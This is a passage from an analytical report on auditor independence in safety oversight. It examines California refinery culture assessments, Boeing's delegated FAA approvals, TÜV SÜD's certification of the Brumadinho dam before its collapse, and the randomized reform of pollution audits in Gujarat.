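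The Chemical Safety Board had several objections to the revised arrangement as it stood in 2016. The regulator left the accreditation of audit firms to approved bodies and had approved only one, the industry-sponsored Center for Offshore Safety. No law required auditors to behave independently or consistently, and one audit firm, DNV GL, said that some competitors audited facilities that were not operating, which it refused to do. DNV GL had a commercial interest in criticising its competitors, but the rules on the minimum length of an audit also allowed wide differences in depth.

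Another concern was that the regulator had come to rely mainly on audit reports to learn whether an operator's system worked. Its staff attended some audits, though the rule did not require this. If they stopped, they would lose contact with crews and equipment and gradually become less able to recognise a bad audit. British regulators used third-party audits to supplement their own inspections, and valued the "creative tension" of arguing with an operator face to face. In December 2015 the American regulator announced a trial of extra inspections at higher-risk facilities, which could restore some of that contact.

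In May 2016 another National Academies committee called for an independent offshore safety organisation that does no lobbying, in *Sustaining Strong Safety Culture for Offshore Oil and Gas Operations* (2016). According to The Maritime Executive's *Call for Action on Offshore Safety Culture* (2016), the committee suggested separating the Center for Offshore Safety from the American Petroleum Institute, the trade association that had created it. Separation would make it easier for the centre to withdraw accreditation from a lenient audit firm, but operators would still choose and pay their auditors.

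## California refineries and Boeing: team membership fixed by law

American offshore operators may fill most of an audit team with their own employees, but in two other industries, lawmakers and regulators have decided who must take part. California requires each oil refinery to put a workers' representative on the team that assesses its safety culture. In 2020 Congress listed the kinds of people who would examine safety at Boeing, whose employees were already approving aircraft on the government's behalf.

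### Contra Costa County goes first

Contra Costa County, near San Francisco, has several refineries. In 2006 it changed its industrial safety ordinance to require refineries and chemical plants to assess their safety culture. The county finished its guidance in November 2009 (Contra Costa Health, 2011). Companies then had a year to complete a first assessment, and they must repeat it at least every five years.

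The ordinance largely lets the company choose the method. Auditors use the Contra Costa Health checklist to determine whether a site used at least one of four methods (a written survey, interviews, observation or focus groups) or an equivalent the county had approved. A refinery could therefore comply with a survey alone, the method that failed at Snorre Alpha.

However, the county has ways to deal with a poor assessment. Its inspectors review each one when they audit the site. Contra Costa Health can also do its own assessment after a major accident or a near miss, or if an audit turns up problems. Under its *Safety Evaluation* guidance, the county may also require a third-party evaluation of a site's culture, management systems and human factors, partly to give the community more say.

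The requirement did not at first cover Chevron's Richmond refinery, the site of the county's best-known accident, because the city of Richmond has its own ordinance and in June 2011 had not yet adopted the county's changes. On 6 August 2012, a chemical release and fire at the refinery led 15,000 people to seek medical attention. Richmond later copied the county's ordinance word for word, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Status Change Summary*.

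### California's rule of 2017

The Chevron fire also led the state to write new safety rules for refineries, which took effect on 1 October 2017. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries* defines process safety culture in nearly the same words as the NRC, including the reference to competing goals.

A refinery's assessment team must include at least one person who knows refinery operations and at least one employee representative. If the workers have a union, the union provides the representative, who can be an employee or an official of the local or international union. Otherwise the employees choose someone, using procedures that the company sets after consulting them. Workers and their representatives are entitled to take part in every phase of the assessment. They may see the documents the company collects for it, including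 trade secrets, although the company can make them sign a confidentiality agreement.

The team must also consult an expert in assessing process safety culture at refineries, but the expert may be an employee and doesn't have to join the team. Since nobody has to come from outside the company, a refinery can comply with a self-assessment. A team of seven managers and one workers' representative would meet the requirement, and the culture section of the rule doesn't provide for a dissenting report.

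The team must examine how the refinery encourages people to report hazards, how it responds to their reports, whether its bonus schemes discourage reporting, and whether safety comes first in an emergency. These four topics are narrower than the NRC's traits and easier to check. An assessor can count how many hazard reports managers answered within the rule's 30-day limit, but would find it much harder to measure an NRC trait such as a questioning attitude.

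The rule also sets deadlines for what happens afterwards.

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| First assessment and report | 18 months after the rule took effect |
| Later assessments | At least every five years |
| Team's written report | 90 days after the assessment |
| Company shares the report with employees, their representatives and contractors | 60 days after completion |
| Contractors pass it to their own employees | 14 days after they receive it |
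| Company carries out corrective actions | 24 months after the report |
| Team checks whether each action worked | Three years after the report |
| Company replaces actions that failed | Up to six months |

The refinery manager, or someone the manager designates, must sign the assessment report, the plan of action and the record of the later check. This makes it harder for the manager to claim not to have known about a finding. Workers receive all three documents, so they can compare the promised changes with what happens on their shift. The rule does not require the company to publish the documents, but state inspectors can obtain them on request.

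The three-year check is valuable because an organisation can complete every item on an action plan without changing anything that matters. But the team that proposed the actions also judges whether they worked. BP's independent monitor had the same dual role after serving on the Baker Panel.

Managers probably have more freedom to reject the team's advice than the deadlines suggest. To reject a recommendation from a hazard analysis, accident investigation or compliance audit, the company must show in writing that the recommendation rests on factual errors, has nothing to do with process safety or is infeasible, and cost alone doesn't make it infeasible. The company must also record any written comments from the team. But the list of reviews under this procedure leaves out culture assessments, for which the company only has to set priorities "in consultation with" the team and carry out corrective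 actions. The rule is therefore less clear about what a manager must do to refuse to end a bonus for low injury counts than to refuse to install a safer valve.

### What the public can learn from Martinez

Two refineries in Martinez, in Contra Costa County, have undergone public assessments. The first assessment followed an accident in which the Martinez Refining Company released a large amount of catalyst, a material used in refining, over the city and surrounding area. An oversight committee formed after the accident commissioned an investigation, a study of health and ecological risks, and a safety culture assessment. The committee, not the refinery, chose the assessor, Scott Berger and Associates.

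The second assessment covered Marathon's renewable fuels refinery. The *Safety Culture Assessment Report* (2025) includes scores by topic, incident data, a summary of participants' comments and the assessors' original statement of work, which readers can use to check whether the assessors did everything they were hired to do.

Contra Costa Health's audits also show that refineries don't always follow the rules. One found that the Martinez Refining Company's own assessments had not evaluated every required element of safety leadership, and that its improvement plan lacked measures of progress. Another found a refinery overdue for its assessment. A regulator can spot a missing report or topic fairly easily, but it is much harder to tell from a complete report whether the team softened its findings.

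A legal right to take part also doesn't guarantee that companies will respect it. The United Steelworkers' *California Regulators Fine Refiners for Not Involving Workers in Process Safety Management* reports that the state fined refiners for leaving workers out of their planning. In the same article, a union representative recalls that workers at one Martinez refinery had no trouble getting safety information from the company before the rule existed. This is only one person's recollection, but it suggests that a formal right can make a cooperative relationship more legalistic.

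The state says refineries have significantly improved their safety performance under the 2017 rule but still have serious incidents. In October 2025, an explosion at Chevron's El Segundo refinery shot flames into the air and rattled nearby windows. The rule introduced many requirements at once, including new analyses of equipment damage and of accident causes, so the overall record is weak evidence about the effect of culture assessments or of workers' seats on the teams.

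### The dispute over who may represent workers

In 2019 the Western States Petroleum Association, the refiners' trade group, challenged the rule in state and federal court. In the federal case it argued that the National Labor Relations Act, which governs bargaining between employers and unions, overrode the rule. It objected that California had given unions the right to choose team members, when they should have had to negotiate for that right.

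The state settled in 2024 by agreeing to propose changes. The Steelworkers refused to sign and complained that the parties had left them out of the process, according to Inside Climate News' *‘Secret Deal’ in California Would Weaken Regulations for Oil Refineries*.

The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Proposed Text* (2025) would have required every employee representative to be an employee who worked at the site and was qualified for the task. The company could have met its duty to involve workers by giving notice of an activity and considering what participants said. If the union didn't name anyone, the company could have gone ahead without a representative.

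The proposed settlement would have let a union pick a refinery employee for safety reviews, but it would have excluded union safety specialists who did not work at the refinery, such as the union member of the Baker Panel. Gruenberg (2026) overstated this restriction in *Steelworkers, Bluegreen Alliance beat oil giant 'safety' plans*, writing that the settlement would have barred union representatives and other workers from the reviews.

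In its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025), the department argued that on-site employees are the most likely to know a refinery's procedures and how people carry them out day to day. That is a good reason to have at least one on the team, but not to exclude everyone else. On-site employees are also the people a refinery manager can most easily punish. A union official paid by the union has less to fear, so the change would have removed the most independent representatives.

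In September 2026 the state's Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board unanimously rejected the changes (Occupational Health & Safety, *California Board Rejects Changes to Refinery Worker Safety Rules*, 2026). The 2017 rule, including its broad definition of a representative, therefore remains in force.

The workers' seats depend on a regulation that a future board could amend. The Los Angeles Times' *After refinery explosions, California lawmakers move to preserve safety rules* (2026) describes a union-backed bill, Senate Bill 966, that would have put into state law workers' rights to join safety reviews and choose their own representatives. The refiners said it would override the settlement. The governor's finance department objected to its cost and the risk of more litigation, but also warned that leaving the rule unchanged could lead the refiners to sue again. According to CalMatters'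 *SB 966* (2026), an Assembly member had the bill moved to the inactive file on 31 August.

### Boeing employees who act for the regulator

A workers' representative at a refinery can influence a report. Some Boeing employees have much more power, because their approval counts as the government's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that aircraft designs meet its safety rules and that manufacturers build aircraft to the approved designs. It delegates much of this work through Organization Designation Authorization. A manufacturer with this authorization sets up a unit of its own employees, known as unit members, who check designs, test results or finished aircraft on the FAA's behalf and under its supervision. Boeing received its authorization in 2009.

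Suppose Boeing redesigns a door latch. Its engineers test the new latch, and a unit member compares the results with the FAA's requirements. If the unit member approves them, the FAA can rely on that decision without repeating the work. If the unit member refuses, Boeing may have to redesign the latch and delay deliveries. The unit member is supposed to decide as an FAA official would, but Boeing pays the unit member's salary and bears the cost of any refusal.

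The unit member is in effect an auditor paid by the company being audited, which is an extreme case of an insider doing an outsider's job. The NRC, by contrast, bars operators' employees even from conducting third-party culture assessments.

The argument for the scheme is that Boeing's engineers know its aircraft in detail, and the FAA would need many more specialists to do all the checks itself. But as with relying on audit reports offshore, the regulator's own staff risk losing the practice they need to spot mistakes. Senator Cantwell wanted to build up expertise at the FAA so that it could keep pace with new technology, according to her office (2024).

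### The panel that Congress ordered

After the two 737 MAX crashes, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. The act required an expert panel to review manufacturers that held Organization Designation Authorizations (ODAs) for commercial transport aircraft, according to Forecast International's *ODA Review Panel Issues Report on Boeing's Safety Culture* (2024). The panel was to examine Boeing's safety culture, production system and safety management system.

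Congress reserved seats on the team for NASA, the FAA, labour unions, aircraft manufacturers and independent experts. Boeing could not choose a friendly team or end the contract if it disliked the draft. The manufacturers' representatives understood how a delegated unit works, but their own companies might hold the same kind of authorization and want to keep it. The union members had reason to take complaints about managers seriously, but might give them too much weight. Mixing these groups makes it harder for one interest to control the report, though it does not make any member neutral.

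The FAA's position was awkward because the panel was reviewing a scheme that the FAA ran. The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* thanks a data team in the agency's delegation office for help with the analysis. A panel that intended to criticise that office would have been better off with analysts from outside it. The panel addressed 44 of its 53 recommendations to Boeing, seven to the FAA and two to both. Congress had told the panel to concentrate on manufacturers, so this imbalance is not evidence of leniency towards the FAA.

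The panel examined Boeing's policies and activities from 2009 to February 2024. Aviation News reports that the panel reviewed documents, held interviews and meetings, and ran surveys at six company locations. The panel published its report on 26 February 2024, about seven weeks after a plug filling an unused door opening blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX in flight.

Koenig (2024) reports that the expert panel found a "disconnect" between senior management and other employees on safety culture. Boeing kept changing its safety training and procedures, which confused employees. Employees who checked Boeing's aircraft doubted that they could raise problems without retaliation. The panel also criticised Boeing for giving too little weight to human factors and for not involving pilots enough in aircraft design and operation.

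Boeing had already reorganised its delegated unit to protect its members from pressure. According to Patient Safety Learning's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* (2024), which summarises the report, the panel considered the new structure better but found that it still allowed retaliation through salaries and furlough (temporary layoff) rankings.

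Pressure of this kind is hard to detect because no manager has to order an approval. If a unit member who delays a delivery gets a 2% rise while a colleague gets 4%, the manager can defend the difference as an ordinary judgement about performance, and the member may never be able to prove otherwise. Other members will still notice. A rule against interference can't solve this as long as the managers who want an aircraft approved can also influence the pay of the people who approve it.

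### What Boeing and the FAA did next

The panel gave Boeing six months to produce a plan for carrying out the recommendations. The FAA's administrator, Mike Whitaker, cut this to 90 days. In April 2024, two months after the report, Cantwell told a Senate hearing that interference with Boeing's unit members was still happening.

In September 2024 the FAA agreed with all 53 recommendations. The FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) states that the agency and Boeing were addressing them comprehensively and that the FAA was tracking each one to completion. That is the latest update on the FAA's page about the review, and it does not give the number completed.

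The FAA's agreement was encouraging, particularly since some of the criticism was directed at the FAA. But the public cannot tell from this statement whether Boeing has changed how it sets unit members' pay or ranks them for furlough. The FAA could publish a follow-up on each recommendation, as the IAEA did for Borssele, without revealing trade secrets or naming employees.

### Should workers have a seat?

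The best reason to put workers on an assessment team is that they know how people really do the job. A written procedure may require two people for a task that one person has done alone every night for a year. An outsider may not think to ask whether this happens, and a manager may not know. Workers may also speak more freely to a team that includes someone they chose. At the British nuclear site, even an employee nominated by management seems to have reassured suspicious staff.

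The refiners' worry about bargaining is reasonable. A finding that a refinery needs more operators on each shift is a safety recommendation that also supports a union's demand for more jobs. Mike Smith, who chairs the Steelworkers' national oil bargaining programme, gave the union's public response to the California board's decision. A union could exaggerate a hazard to improve its position in pay talks, or play one down to protect members' jobs at a refinery that might close.

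But a safety complaint can still be true when the workers making it have a bargaining interest. In 2026 workers at Marathon's Martinez refinery complained that understaffing and fatigue were putting them in danger. Marathon locked out its union workers during the labour dispute and brought in replacements. Gross (2026) reports in *California Refinery That Locked Out Workers Fined for Safety Violations* that the state then fined the company for not properly training all the replacements. The fine does not prove the earlier complaints, but it shows that a labour dispute can create its own safety problems. An assessment team that ignored the dispute would have missed an important part of the refinery's culture.

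Managers on the team have interests too, including their budgets and bonuses, so the team should require evidence for everyone's claims. If a union representative says that operators are exhausted, or a manager says that staffing is adequate, the team can check overtime records and interview people on several shifts.

Retaliation is the harder problem, because an employee who signs a critical report has to go back to work for the managers it criticises. Choosing a well-liked employee or promising that managers will not interfere does little to prevent it. A safer arrangement would include an employee who knows the site and a representative whom the company does not pay. For a few years after the report, somebody outside the employee's chain of command could review any decision about their pay, promotion or layoff. Boeing's unit members need that protection permanently, because throughout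 their careers they make decisions that could cost their employer money.

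## The Brumadinho dam: certification by a contractor the mine owner paid

Boeing's unit members approve their own employer's aircraft, whereas an outside firm certified the dam at Brumadinho, in the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais. In September 2018 the Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German certification company, declared that the dam, owned by the mining company Vale, was stable. On 25 January 2019 it collapsed and released about 12 million cubic metres of mining waste, killing 270 people (many Brazilian sources give 272, because two of the women who died were pregnant). TÜV SÜD's audit was technical and did not assess safety culture, but Vale had chosen the auditor, paid it and could replace it.

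### Why Vale needed the declaration

A tailings dam holds back the wet waste left after a mine processes its ore. The one at Brumadinho was 86 metres high, and its builders used the upstream method, in which each new section of wall rests partly on the waste behind it. This method is cheap, but it makes the dam vulnerable to liquefaction, in which loose, wet waste suddenly loses its strength and starts to flow, and the wall loses its support.

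Último Segundo's *Justiça alemã decide se TÜV Süd responderá por tragédia em Brumadinho* (2026) explains that dam owners must give Brazil's National Mining Agency a stability declaration from a specialised auditor twice a year, and that operations have to stop without one. An auditor could therefore halt work by refusing to sign, which gave Vale a strong reason to find one who would sign.

### A safety factor of 1.09

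*O rompimento da barragem de Brumadinho*, from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, summarises an investigation report on the dam's history. An auditor found drainage problems in 2003 and recommended a study of liquefaction in 2010. Engineers did not carry out the study until 2014, and they used data from 2005, although the dam had been enlarged twice after 2005. A 2016 study also gave unfavourable results, but the dam received its certificate. Experts had disagreed about whether to apply a method that would have shown an imminent risk of failure or one that showed the dam was stable.

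Vale hired TÜV SÜD's subsidiary in 2017. Engineers judge a dam by its factor of safety, the strength resisting collapse divided by the forces pushing towards it. A slope with a factor below 1 should fail. Engineers want a margin above that because nobody knows the strength of buried waste exactly. For this type of dam, the usual minimum was 1.3 in an "undrained" analysis, which assumes that water cannot escape from the waste quickly enough to relieve the pressure. TÜV SÜD calculated a factor of 1.09, according to World Mine Tailings Failures' *Corrego Feijao Safety Audit Summary* (2019).

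If the engineers overestimated the strength of the waste by 10%, a dam with a calculated safety factor of 1.09 should fail, because its real factor would be about 0.99, while a dam with a calculated factor of 1.3 should still stand, with a real factor of about 1.18.

TÜV SÜD's engineers also had poor data. World Mine Tailings Failures notes that the calculation depended on unreliable water pressure readings. None of the instruments for detecting movement inside the dam had been installed correctly. Nobody had studied the foundation or the earthquake risk, so the auditors could not tell what might set off liquefaction. These problems called for a wider safety margin than usual.

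TÜV SÜD's analyses of the dam had failed to reach the official safety level, and investigators concluded that its staff got around this by attaching conditions to the certificate, according to BBC findings carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. One condition was that there should be no explosions near the dam, which is hard to guarantee in a mining area. Such conditions can be legitimate, but somebody has to check that the mine observes them. TÜV SÜD has described its declaration as an account of the dam's condition at the time, accompanied by a very comprehensive report, but an official who saw only the word "stable" would not have learned how narrow the safety margin was.

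### The messages and the auditor who refused

The claimants in a German lawsuit rely on internal TÜV SÜD messages from May 2018. Estado de Minas' *Caso Brumadinho* (2026) reports that employees worried in these messages that the firm could lose contracts with Vale if it refused to certify some of Vale's structures. Prosecutors in Minas Gerais believe the messages show that staff knew the dam was unstable and gave in to pressure. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Brazil prosecutor arrests employees of Vale* reports that the prosecutors also allege Vale executives told a TÜV SÜD engineer to sign "or risk losing the contract".

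TÜV SÜD signed off on a detailed audit of the dam in June 2018. Vale hired Tractebel, a subsidiary of the French energy company Engie, for the declaration due in September, but Tractebel's inspectors refused to approve the dam. Vale then rehired TÜV SÜD, which certified the dam, according to the timeline in Public Eye's *When commodity traders get caught*, which cites the Brazilian authorities.

Prosecutors allege that Vale's geotechnical unit replaced unwilling external auditors "on more than one occasion", according to Insurance Journal's *Brazil Miner Vale Fired Inspection Firm for Refusing to Certify Dam’s Safety* (2019). Vale had created the unit to improve safety after another deadly dam collapse in 2015.

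Much of this evidence comes from prosecutors and claimants, and no criminal court has yet ruled on it. The messages show that TÜV SÜD's employees were thinking about lost business when they considered whether to certify, but they don't prove by themselves that anyone signed for that reason. The sequence of auditors is damaging to Vale even without the messages, because after Tractebel refused, Vale should have examined the dam more closely instead of returning to the firm that had already passed it.

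### What Vale and TÜV SÜD say

TÜV SÜD denies legal responsibility. In a statement quoted in Estado de Minas' *Brumadinho* (2026), it says that the declarations complied with the law and technical standards, that the dam was stable when its subsidiary issued them, and that officials who inspected the site in November 2018 found no safety problems. It adds that qualified engineers in Brazil prepared the declarations and that the German parent company was not involved. It also argues that nobody has conclusively shown that the certificate caused the collapse.

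Vale says regular internal and external audits detected no sign of imminent danger. Its chief financial officer said in 2019 that senior managers had never seen an internal report warning of a heightened risk.

People living or working below a dam need to know whether it has an adequate margin, which a factor of safety of 1.3 is meant to provide. TÜV SÜD's claim of stability is true only in the narrow sense that the dam's factor of safety, 1.09, was above 1 and the dam stood for another four months. Vale's defence is weaker, because an audit offers little reassurance if the company could replace an auditor who gave an answer it didn't want.

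The argument about causation is more serious. In 2021 Brazil's Federal Police concluded that drilling into the dam and injecting water had triggered the liquefaction. If so, the dam might have stood longer without the drilling, but a dam with a larger safety margin might have survived it. The claimants also argue that if TÜV SÜD had refused to certify the dam, the authorities would have warned people and evacuated the area. The mud crushed a Vale dining hall, so an evacuation could have saved lives even if the dam had still collapsed.

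### Changing the auditor, selling it other work and skipping the check

Vale's freedom to change auditors would have been a problem even if every auditor were honest. Suppose a dam is so doubtful that only one auditor in five would pass it. A company that can try three auditors who judge independently has a 49% chance of finding at least one who will sign, and the regulator sees only the signature. If Vale had been required to report every refusal to the mining agency, with the auditor's reasons, the agency would have known about Tractebel's objection. Vale could still have argued that Tractebel was wrong, but only with the agency's knowledge.

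TÜV SÜD's other work for Vale created a separate problem. An auditor with one contract risks only that contract by refusing, whereas TÜV SÜD's employees were worried about several. The firm had also been advising Vale on the dam before it certified it. The Brazilian government's accident investigation lists TÜV SÜD reports numbered 2017 among the studies of the dam's stability, alongside work by Geoconsultoria and Potamos. A firm that has already analysed a dam for its owner will find it awkward to announce a year later that the dam is unsafe. Banning other work would have reduced both pressures, but TÜV SÜD would still have wanted Vale to hire it for the next declaration. (One disaster can't show how much payment by the client sways auditors in general, which researchers have measured in other fields.)

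The lack of an independent check on the calculation mattered most in this case. An engineer who did not work for Vale or TÜV SÜD could have compared the safety factor of 1.09 with the benchmark of 1.3 in a few minutes, and discovered soon after that the water-pressure readings were unreliable. TÜV SÜD now cites the officials' November visit in its defence, but the visit doesn't support the calculation. The officials could look for cracks and leaks, but a visual inspection can't reveal the strength of waste deep inside a dam. The NRC, by contrast, reads samples of a contractor's raw data to check whether they support the conclusions.

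Auditors became much stricter after the dam collapsed. Safe to Work's *Vale fails safety certification for 17 dams and dikes* reports that external auditors refused to renew the certificates of 13 Vale dams and four dikes. According to Vale, they had re-examined the available data with new models and more conservative assumptions about strength. The auditors may have been too lenient before the collapse, or too cautious afterwards because police had arrested fellow auditors. Either way, the verdict depended heavily on the auditors' discretion, which makes it important whom they are afraid of upsetting.

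### New rules in Brazil and worldwide

Brazil banned upstream tailings dams, the most fragile type, by law in 2020 and ordered owners to decommission existing ones. The mining agency had already written the minimum safety factor of 1.3 for undrained analyses into its rules in 2019, which makes it harder for an auditor to justify accepting a lower number. Neither change stops owners from choosing and paying their auditors.

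The international response addressed the reviewers more directly. The Global Tailings Review, convened by the mining industry's international council, the UN Environment Programme and an investors' network, wrote the *Global Industry Standard on Tailings Management* (2020). The standard is voluntary, and its strictest rules apply to dams whose failure would have "Very High" or "Extreme" consequences.

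| Weakness at Brumadinho | What the standard requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Vale could replace an unwilling auditor | A different contractor for each successive dam safety review, and publication of a summary of important findings | The operator still picks the next contractor and need not announce that one refused to sign |
| The auditor had other business with Vale | Reviewers certify in writing that they follow best practice in avoiding conflicts of interest | No outright ban on work for the same company at its other dams |
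| Nobody rechecked the calculation | An independent review board for the most dangerous dams, and a safety review at least every five years | The board reports to a company executive, not to the regulator |

The rule against consecutive reviews removes one motive for leniency, because the contractor cannot do the next review of the same dam. The next reviewer also has no earlier verdict to defend. But the rule makes changes of contractor routine, so outsiders will find it harder to notice when a company has dropped one for being too critical. The rule covers only the periodic safety reviews, which may be five or ten years apart, and not twice-yearly declarations like the one TÜV SÜD signed.

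The review boards are a better remedy for a bad calculation. A board follows a dam from planning to closure and reviews the report that sets out the assumptions behind its design. Its members must not have been directly involved in designing or operating that dam. *Leveraging Knowledge and Experience of a Well-Formed Independent Tailings Review Board* (Gerritsen, Johndrow and colleagues, 2023), written by engineers from mining companies and consultancies, reports that they have used such boards for more than 30 years. The standard thus requires companies that adopt it to follow an established practice. However, the operator appoints the board, and an executive who dislikes the board's advice may be the only person outside the board who has read all of it.

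For dams that could fail suddenly, the standard also requires conservative design "independent of trigger mechanisms", which is a sensible answer to the dispute about what triggered the collapse. An auditor applying this rule could reject a safety factor of 1.09 without having to predict the drilling at Brumadinho or rule out explosions.

A new institute is supposed to oversee companies' compliance with the standard. It will have a nine-member board drawn from different groups and will depend on fees, according to Engineering News' *Independent tailings management body launched to oversee conformance with global standard*. If mining companies pay those fees, the institute will still depend on the industry, but any single company will have less influence over it than Vale had over TÜV SÜD.

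### The court cases in 2026

Brazil's federal court began hearing witnesses on 23 February 2026, seven years after the collapse. The court has planned 76 hearings, the last in May 2027, according to Correio Braziliense's *Tragédia de Brumadinho* (2026). After the hearings, the judge can decide whether to send the case to a jury (Portal do Holanda, *Após 7 anos, Justiça inicia audiências sobre a tragédia de Brumadinho*, 2026).

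The defendants are 16 people and both companies. Prosecutors have charged the individuals with 270 counts of homicide, alleging that they knowingly accepted the risk of deaths. Vale's former chief executive, Fabio Schvartsman, is a defendant again. A regional court ended the case against him in 2024 for lack of evidence, but the Superior Court of Justice reopened it in April 2026, according to Boa Vista Agora's *STJ autoriza retomada de ação contra ex-presidente da Vale* (2026).

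In June the same court refused to stop the cases against three TÜV SÜD professionals and a Vale engineer. Their lawyers had argued that the police finding about the drilling contradicted the original charges, which did not name a trigger. Gazeta's *STJ mantém ações contra funcionários por rompimento da barragem em Brumadinho* reports that the judges unanimously rejected this argument. The judge who wrote the decision reasoned that long neglect and a final trigger could both have contributed to the collapse, and left the technical dispute for the trial.

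The US securities regulator, the SEC (2022), accused Vale of manipulating safety audits since 2016 and misleading investors. Vale denied the allegations at the time (Insurance Journal, *SEC Sues Brazilian Miner Vale Over ‘False and Misleading’ Claims*, 2022). It later settled for about $56 million without admitting or denying them (Claims Journal, *Brazilian Miner Vale to Pay $56 Million*, 2023).

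The civil case in Munich is the most direct test of whether an auditor must pay for a wrong certificate. In it, 1,456 relatives and survivors and two Brazilian municipalities are seeking more than €600 million from TÜV SÜD. The court follows German procedure but applies Brazilian law, and it has appointed experts on that law and on dam safety. It scheduled hearings for 2, 3 and 10 December 2026 to question three TÜV SÜD engineers about the risks they identified in 2018 and the analyses behind the declaration. Último Segundo expects a decision in 2027. A separate criminal case in Germany is moving so slowly that the time limit for prosecution may run out.

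## Experiments and data on who picks, pays and staffs the auditors

When one auditor refused to certify the dam at Brumadinho, Vale could go to another. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat could also choose the firms that measured their pollution, until an experiment in 2009 and 2010 removed that choice for about half of 473 plants. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the results. Because the plants that lost their choice were selected at random, the experiment is much better evidence about auditors' incentives than any single accident.

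### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Gujarat's High Court introduced the audits in 1996 because government inspections were failing to enforce pollution limits. A plant with high pollution potential had to hire an audit firm, which visited for about a day in each of three seasons. The firm measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, then reported to the plant and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

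The regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that audit reports were unreliable, even though the rules looked strict. Audit teams needed technical qualifications, a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were presumably skipping some of the measurements.

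The researchers and the regulator changed the system for 233 plants and left it alone for the other 240. The treatment had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
- The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of a recheck, but the visits were unannounced.
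- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the rechecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to a sample of the comparison plants, so the researchers could check the auditors' readings under both systems.

### Readings just under the limit

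The clearest results are for dust and soot from boiler chimneys. At the comparison plants, auditors reported that 93% of readings were within the legal limit and 73% were between 75% and 100% of it. In the rechecks, 19% of readings were in that range and 59% were over the limit.

The auditors' readings clustered just under the legal limit, but the rechecks did not, which they would have done if plants had been running their boilers just inside the law. The auditors seem to have invented numbers low enough to pass but not so low that they looked suspicious. They also reported figures just under the limit for some very clean plants, perhaps because that was cheaper than taking a proper sample.

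Across all pollutants, auditors at the comparison plants falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The treatment cut these false reports by about 80%. Some remained, since 39% of the treatment group's dust readings still fell in the band just under the limit, compared with 14% of the rechecks.

Some audit firms worked in both groups at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a passing reading at a plant in the treatment group than at one that had hired it in the ordinary way. The new system therefore changed how individual firms reported, rather than only attracting honest auditors.

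About six months after the last audits, plants in the treatment group were also polluting less than comparison plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the research centre with which the four economists work, reports a 28% fall. Nearly all of the fall was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. The estimate is also affected by extreme readings from a few comparison plants. It drops to 0.11 if the researchers cap the highest 1% of readings, though other samples from the same plants suggest that the extreme readings were genuine.

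Accurate reports changed behaviour mainly at the dirtiest plants because the regulator was likely to penalise those plants severely. When its own inspectors found a plant just over the limit, it threatened closure or cut off utilities less than 10% of the time. For plants at more than ten times the limit, it did so more than 70% of the time. An accurate culture assessment that nobody acts on would probably achieve as little as the FAA's 2016 survey did.

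### A small model of the auditor's choice

Suppose an auditor has measured a reading over the limit and must decide whether to report it. Let *p* be the chance of a recheck, *F* the penalty if a recheck exposes a false report, and *V* the value of the client's future business, which the auditor will lose by being honest. An auditor who cares only about money will tell the truth when

*p* × *F* > *V*

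Random assignment and pooled pay reduce *V*, because the plant can neither dismiss nor rehire the auditor. Rechecks raise *p*. A higher fee raises *F*, because an auditor then loses more profit if the regulator strikes it off. Pay for accuracy raises *F* further, by up to 17,500 rupees per audit. *V* may not fall to zero, because a plant can still offer a bribe, and a reputation for leniency may win the auditor business from plants outside the scheme.

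The figures in the table are invented. Rechecks raise *p* from 1% to 20%, and random assignment with pooled pay cuts *V* from 30,000 rupees to 2,000. Each cell compares the expected penalty (*p* × *F*) with *V*.

| Reform | If the penalty is 500,000 rupees | If the penalty is 100,000 rupees |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 < 30,000, so the auditor lies | 1,000 < 30,000, so the auditor lies |
| Random assignment and pooled pay | 5,000 > 2,000, truth | 1,000 < 2,000, lies |
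| Rechecks | 100,000 > 30,000, truth | 20,000 < 30,000, lies |
| Both | 100,000 > 2,000, truth | 20,000 > 2,000, truth |

Either reform alone would be enough to make the auditor honest under the larger penalty, but under the smaller one the regulator must adopt both. The Gujarat experiment compared plants with none of the reforms to plants with all of them, and the columns show the same result in those two rows. The experiment therefore cannot show which reform was responsible for the effect, or whether any of them would have worked alone. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each reform separately.

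There is weaker evidence about two of the parts, pay for accuracy and rechecks. Reported pollution in the treatment group fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when pay for accuracy began. But every auditor in the group moved to the new pay at the same time, so something else could have caused the jump. Audit firms also reported more accurately at comparison plants soon after a recheck of one of their clients, which suggests that the risk of exposure mattered. The higher fee alone probably would not have achieved much, because an auditor whose work nobody checked could have kept the extra money without reporting more accurately.

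### The same remedies on a larger scale

In 2012, Gujarat's regulator approved random assignment of auditors, a set fee and rechecks by academic auditors, and it put them into practice in January 2015, according to the research funder 3ie (2019). Software now assigns the auditors, so officials cannot steer a friendly one to a favoured plant. The plants pay a fixed charge, and companies in other industries could likewise pay for their audits without choosing the auditor or setting the fee.

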